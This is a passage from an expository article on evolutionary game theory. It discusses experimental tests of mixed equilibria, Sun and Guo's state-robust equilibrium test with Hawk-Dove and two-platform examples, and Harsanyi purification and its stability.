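Showing everyone the same display also removes differences in how much people know. In later work by Arigapudi and colleagues, stable mixing often depends on some agents having little information and others a lot, as when first-time house buyers deal with seasoned investors. Neither experiment reproduced that situation, so their two-population results apply best to markets or contests in which everyone can follow the averages.

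### Beyond Hawk-Dove

Larger data sets exist for games whose only equilibrium is mixed. Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura (2008) ran 12 games that resemble Matching Pennies, with 864 subjects in 108 groups. Each group had two populations of four, and in each of 200 rounds every subject played a random member of the other population. Arigapudi and colleagues report that equilibria based on small samples of opponents' actions or of payoffs predicted behaviour better than Nash equilibrium or quantal response equilibrium.

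*Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (2012) looked for cycles in Selten and Chmura's data, because play that circles a mixed equilibrium can still match it on average, and compared them with two versions of the replicator dynamic. Six of the 12 games were constant-sum, and each of the other six had the same Nash equilibrium as one of those, so the design can also separate the effect of the equilibrium's position from the effect of the payoffs.

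*Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game* (2022) combines theory with an experiment on a game with four strategies. In *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024) used control theory to change a game's dynamics and steer subjects towards a chosen equilibrium. The long-run distribution of strategies, the cycles and the speed of convergence all matched the evolutionary predictions. When a game has several equilibria, a designer may therefore be able to influence which one people reach, as well as predict it.

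## Whether a tie in payoffs is enough to support a mix

In the Hawk-Dove experiments, single populations settled close to two thirds Hawks, the share at which Hawk and Dove have equal payoffs. At that share no agent would gain by switching, but agents also have no reason to divide two to one rather than in some other proportion. The tie holds only at exactly two thirds, since Hawk has the higher payoff at 66% Hawks and Dove has the higher payoff at 67%. Theorists disagree about whether such a mix is a sound prediction.

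### A reported mix and the true state

The case against comes from Sun and Guo. Anyone who uses an equilibrium as a forecast or a recommendation rarely knows the state exactly. A platform may estimate it from incomplete data, for example, or an agency may rely on a sample. Sun and Guo therefore keep the reported state x fixed and calculate payoffs at a nearby state y, which stands for the true one. The state x is a state-robust equilibrium if it has a neighbourhood such that

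x^p belongs to m_p B^p(y) for every population p and every state y in the neighbourhood.

The Nash condition requires this only at y = x.

The opposite of robustness is structural exposure. Define the gap of strategy i as

G^p_i(y) = F^p_i(y) − (the average payoff of the reported mix x^p at y).

Strategy i exposes x if its gap is positive at states arbitrarily close to x. Sun and Guo prove that x is state-robust exactly when no strategy exposes it. If no strategy does, each strategy has a neighbourhood of x in which its gap is never positive. Because there are finitely many strategies, the intersection of these neighbourhoods is also a neighbourhood of x, and no strategy has a positive gap in it. With infinitely many strategies, the intersection could contain only x.

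The single-population Hawk-Dove game has only one Nash equilibrium, with two thirds Hawks. If this mix is reported but the true share of Hawks is 70%, Hawk's payoff is 0.25, Dove's is 0.30 and the mix's is 0.267, so Dove does better than the mix by 0.033. This gap shrinks as the true share approaches two thirds, but it stays positive until the share gets there. If the true share is below two thirds, Hawk does better than the mix. The game therefore has no state-robust equilibrium. Sun and Guo treat this result as informative, because it means that no report about the game would stay correct under small errors in the state.

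### Why a robust mix needs identical payoffs

Suppose a population uses strategies i and j at a state-robust equilibrium. Its equilibrium mix is still a best response at every nearby state y, so i and j both have the highest payoff at y. Their payoffs must therefore be equal throughout the neighbourhood, not just at the equilibrium.

The condition is even stronger in affine games, where each payoff is a constant plus a weighted sum of the masses on the strategies. Random matching produces affine games, and so do road networks whose delays rise linearly with traffic. The difference between two affine payoffs is also affine, so two strategies that earn the same payoff throughout a neighbourhood earn the same payoff at every state.

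Sun and Guo give an example in which firms can comply with a rule in two ways that always pay 0, while a third option pays −1 or less. Every split between the two methods is state-robust. But this requires the tie to persist when the population shares change, which is a demanding condition. In the coupled Hawk-Dove game, where an agent has a share w of its meetings inside its own population, Hawk's advantage in population 1 is 1 − 1.5w h1 − 1.5(1 − w)h2. A mix of Hawks and Doves there would be robust only if the constant and both coefficients were zero, but the constant is 1.

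Almost every affine game therefore has only pure state-robust equilibria. The exceptions form a finite collection of lower-dimensional sets in the space of all affine games, so a small random change in payoffs would almost surely turn an exception into a game that isn't one. If a game with only pure state-robust equilibria also has no ties at pure states, its state-robust equilibria are exactly its strict equilibria.

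This corollary rules out many ordinary predictions. In the example of the two towns, 1,100 drivers from A and 700 from B use the motorway, and every trip takes 28 minutes. If 100 more drivers from B joined them, the motorway would take 29 minutes and the country road would still take 28. Each driver from A would then do better on the country road, so the equilibrium fails the test.

Other definitions of robustness are less strict. In *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2019) combine three kinds of perturbation in games with a continuum of players. They prove that the resulting kind of equilibrium always exists, even if each player must use a pure strategy, though different players can still choose different ones.

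### Buyers and sellers on two platforms

Sun and Guo apply their test to a market in which buyers and sellers, two populations of mass 1, each choose between platforms A and B. Let b be the share of buyers on A and s the share of sellers on A. With one choice of their parameters, the payoffs are:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer gets | 2s | 1 − s |
| A seller gets | 2b | 1 − b |

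Buyers are indifferent when s = 1/3, and sellers are indifferent when b = 1/3. The game has three Nash equilibria: everybody on A, everybody on B, and a mixed state with a third of each side on A.

Suppose there are 3,000 buyers and 3,000 sellers, with 1,000 of each on A and the rest on B. If one more buyer joins A, a seller's payoff is 2 × 1,001/3,000 = 0.6673 on A and 1,999/3,000 = 0.6663 on B, so every seller does better on A. If sellers then move to A, buyers will prefer A too, and the market will tip towards it. If one buyer had left A instead, the market would have tipped towards B.

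The two states with everybody on one platform are strict equilibria, so they are state-robust, but they tolerate errors of different sizes. "Everybody on A" remains a best response as long as at least a third of the other side is on A, while "everybody on B" fails once more than a third of the other side is on A. Both states pass the test, even though everybody would earn 2 on A and only 1 on B. Sun and Guo leave the choice between them to other considerations, such as history or welfare.

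### Finding the exposing direction

In an affine game, a computer can settle whether a Nash equilibrium x is state-robust. A strategy with a negative gap at x can't expose it, because the gap stays negative nearby. That leaves strategies whose gap is exactly zero. For each of these, the test looks for a direction of change in the state that raises the gap as fast as possible, subject to three limits:

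- the changes within each population add up to zero;
- a strategy that nobody uses can't lose mass;
- no single change is larger than 1 in absolute size.

This is a linear program, a standard problem that software solves quickly. If the largest possible rate is zero, the strategy doesn't expose x. If it is positive, the solution also identifies the error that would make the report wrong. At the mixed state of the platform game, all four programs have positive values:

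| Switch tested | Gap | Error that raises the gap | Value of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers to A | 2b − 2/3 | more buyers on A | 2 |
| Sellers to B | 1/3 − b | fewer buyers on A | 1 |
| Buyers to A | 2s − 2/3 | more sellers on A | 2 |
| Buyers to B | 1/3 − s | fewer sellers on A | 1 |

An equilibrium at the edge of the state space can be state-robust even if two strategies tie. Suppose that strategy 1 always has a payoff of 0 and strategy 2 has a payoff of minus the share of agents who use it. If everybody uses strategy 1, the two strategies tie, so the equilibrium is not strict. Strategy 2's payoff could exceed strategy 1's only if strategy 2's share fell below zero, which is impossible. The linear program therefore has the value zero, and the equilibrium is state-robust.

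Other ties at the edge do not make a state state-robust. Suppose a technical standard pays each user its quality plus the share of agents who use it, and two standards have qualities 3 and 2. If everybody uses the worse standard, it pays 2 + 1 = 3, and a lone user of the better one also gets 3. But if 1% of agents use the better standard, it pays 3.01 and the worse one pays 2.99. If standards instead paid their quality plus 1.5 times the share of users, the worse standard would pay 3.5 when everybody used it, and that state would be state-robust.

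### The hybrid equilibrium

At w = 0.4, the coupled Hawk-Dove game has a hybrid equilibrium at (1, 1/6), where population 1 is all Hawks and one sixth of population 2 are Hawks. The report about population 1 passes the test because Hawk's payoff there is 0.25 higher than Dove's. If population 1 is all Hawks, Hawk remains its better choice until 44% of population 2 are Hawks.

The report about population 2 fails. Hawk's advantage in that population is 1 − 0.9h1 − 0.6h2, which is zero at the equilibrium. If 5% of population 1 were Doves, the advantage would be 0.045, and every member of population 2 would do better as a Hawk. If population 2 had a few more Hawks than reported, every member of it would do better as a Dove. The hybrid therefore fails the test, although it is a Taylor ESS and attracts nearby states under both the replicator and the best-response dynamic.

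The same reasoning applies to the rest of the coupled game. For w below 1/3, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are strict equilibria and pass. At w = 1/3, Hawk and Dove tie in population 2 at (1, 0). Adding Hawks to population 2 would make Hawk do worse than Dove there, but adding a few Doves to population 1 would make Hawk do better, so the state does not pass. Above 1/3, at least one population mixes at every equilibrium, and no state passes.

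### Private tastes that produce the mix

John Harsanyi proposed a different explanation for why agents would divide in the right proportions. In his 1973 model, each player's payoffs include a small private component. The original game's equilibrium may be mixed, but these components give almost every player a single best choice. Harsanyi proved that almost every mixed equilibrium of almost every ordinary game is the limit of such pure equilibria as the private components shrink, a result called purification. *Evolution with Diverse Preferences* (Ely and Sandholm, 2000) applies this idea to a large population in which agents with all the possible tastes are present at once.

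Suppose that each agent in the single-population Hawk-Dove game has a private taste t for playing Hawk, and that tastes are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. At a Hawk share of h, an agent plays Hawk if

1 − 1.5h + t > 0.

The share of agents who satisfy this condition is (0.1 + 1 − 1.5h)/0.2. At equilibrium it must equal h, so h = 1.1/1.7, or about 64.7%. Agents with a taste above −0.029 play Hawk, and the others play Dove. Nobody randomises, and only agents exactly at the cutoff are indifferent. If tastes range only from −0.01 to 0.01, the share is 66.4%, and it approaches two thirds as the range shrinks further. The agents need not know the equilibrium proportions.

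The hybrid equilibrium also has a purified version when players have private tastes. With tastes between −0.1 and 0.1, everybody in population 1 still plays Hawk, because its advantage there is larger than any taste against it. In population 2, the 25% with the strongest taste for Hawk play it. With tastes a tenth as large, that share falls to 17.7%, close to one sixth.

*Evolution in Bayesian Games I* (Ely and Sandholm, 2004) shows that diverse tastes also make the best-response dynamic unambiguous at a tie. When tastes vary smoothly enough, only a few agents are indifferent at any state, and the dynamic follows a single path from each starting state.

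### When a purified mix is stable

A purified mix may still be unstable. In Hawk-Dove the mix is stable, because extra Hawks lower Hawk's payoff, so some agents near the cutoff switch to Dove and the share of Hawks falls back. On the two platforms, the same kind of tastes gives an unstable equilibrium with 32.1% of each side on A. If the share of buyers on A rises by one percentage point, A's advantage for sellers rises by 0.03. Since tastes span a range of 0.2, 15% of sellers then prefer to switch to A, and the market tips.

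The result changes if nobody is close to indifferent. Suppose that a third of each side privately prefers A by between 0.05 and 0.1, and the other two thirds prefer B by the same amounts. Sellers then keep their choices as long as A's advantage, 3b − 1, stays between −0.05 and 0.05. With 3,000 buyers, no seller switches while between 950 and 1,050 of them are on A, so one more buyer no longer tips the market. Ely and Sandholm prove that any symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game has a stable purification of this kind, and the private preferences can be arbitrarily small.

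But this protection is limited. If tastes were a tenth as large, 6 extra buyers would be enough to tip sellers out of the mix. The distribution of tastes must also match the mix. If 40% of each side preferred A and chose it, A's advantage would be 0.2, more than anybody's taste for B, and everybody would move to A. Harsanyi's theorem works for any distribution of small private components, but stability in games like this one requires particular distributions, and nothing in the game explains why tastes would be distributed that way.

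No such coincidence is needed in a single population with a fully mixed ESS. Ely and Sandholm report a theorem of Hofbauer and Sandholm that if tastes are smoothly distributed and every combination of them is possible, such a game has exactly one equilibrium, and play converges to it from every starting point. For two-player games generally, *Evolution in Bayesian games II* (Sandholm 2007) gives sufficient conditions for a purified equilibrium to be stable, and others for it to be unstable.

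In the coupled Hawk-Dove game, private tastes work like logit noise. At w = 0.4, the purified mix with equal shares of Hawks is unstable if tastes are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, but stable if the range is wider than −0.15 to 0.15. For w above 1/2, it is stable however narrow the range is.

*Evolution and mixed strategies* (2001) examines the same tension between Selten's theorem, which excludes mixed strategies when agents can condition on their roles, and Harsanyi's argument that every mixed equilibrium is nearly a strict one. The paper finds that approximations of mixed equilibria are hard to invade, and so likely to persist, when private payoff differences are relatively important and agents can't identify roles reliably.

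Sun and Guo reply that purification changes the payoffs, while their test keeps the payoffs fixed. The two results are compatible. If the buyers and sellers who prefer A form separate populations from those who prefer B, the market has four populations, each with one strictly best platform. The state with a third of each side on A is then a strict equilibrium and passes the test.

### Whether a report stays right and whether behaviour returns

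The main reply from evolutionary game theory is that a change in the best response can be what holds a mix in place. When there are too many Hawks, Dove pays more, which draws agents back towards the mix. Sun and Guo count the same change as a failure of the report. The two views compare different payoffs at the disturbed state:

| Payoff at the disturbed state | Hawk-Dove, 70% Hawks | Platforms, 35% of each side on A |
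|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0.3000 | 0.7000 |
| Equilibrium mix | 0.2667 | 0.6667 |
| Current mix | 0.2650 | 0.6675 |

State-robustness can't distinguish a mix that recovers from one that collapses, because it compares the equilibrium mix with the best strategy, and the equilibrium mix earns less in both games. Evolutionary stability compares the equilibrium mix with the current mix. The equilibrium mix earns more than the current mix in Hawk-Dove, where behaviour tends to return to equilibrium, and less on the platforms, where the market tips.

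No mixed state can satisfy both requirements. If a mix is state-robust, its strategies pay the same at all nearby states. Agents could then move between those strategies without gain or loss, so the state would fail both Taylor's and Cressman's conditions. In the example of the two compliance methods, nothing would bring firms back to an even split after they had drifted to 60–40. For a mix to recover from such a drift, its strategies' payoffs have to become unequal when the proportions change, which means the mix is not state-robust.

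The test therefore rejects the equilibrium of a strictly contractive game whenever a population mixes in it, even though the best-response dynamic reaches that equilibrium from every starting state. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's geometric description, moving in the direction of the current payoffs never takes the state of any contractive game further from equilibrium.

Sun and Guo accept that a mix can fail their test and still be evolutionarily stable. Their question matters when someone has to act on a fixed report. They also let the analyst replace "all nearby states" with a particular range of uncertainty. Suppose a survey finds that between 90% and 100% of sellers are on platform A. A buyer who chooses A gets at least 1.8 and would get at most 0.1 on B, so the advice to use A is safe. If the survey instead finds between 31% and 35%, neither platform is best across the whole range.

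The test also counts any gain from switching, however small. If the true share of Hawks is one percentage point above two thirds, an agent who follows the reported mix earns 0.01 less than a Dove. This is about 3% of the equilibrium payoff of 1/3, and a slight personal preference for one strategy or a small cost of switching could outweigh it.
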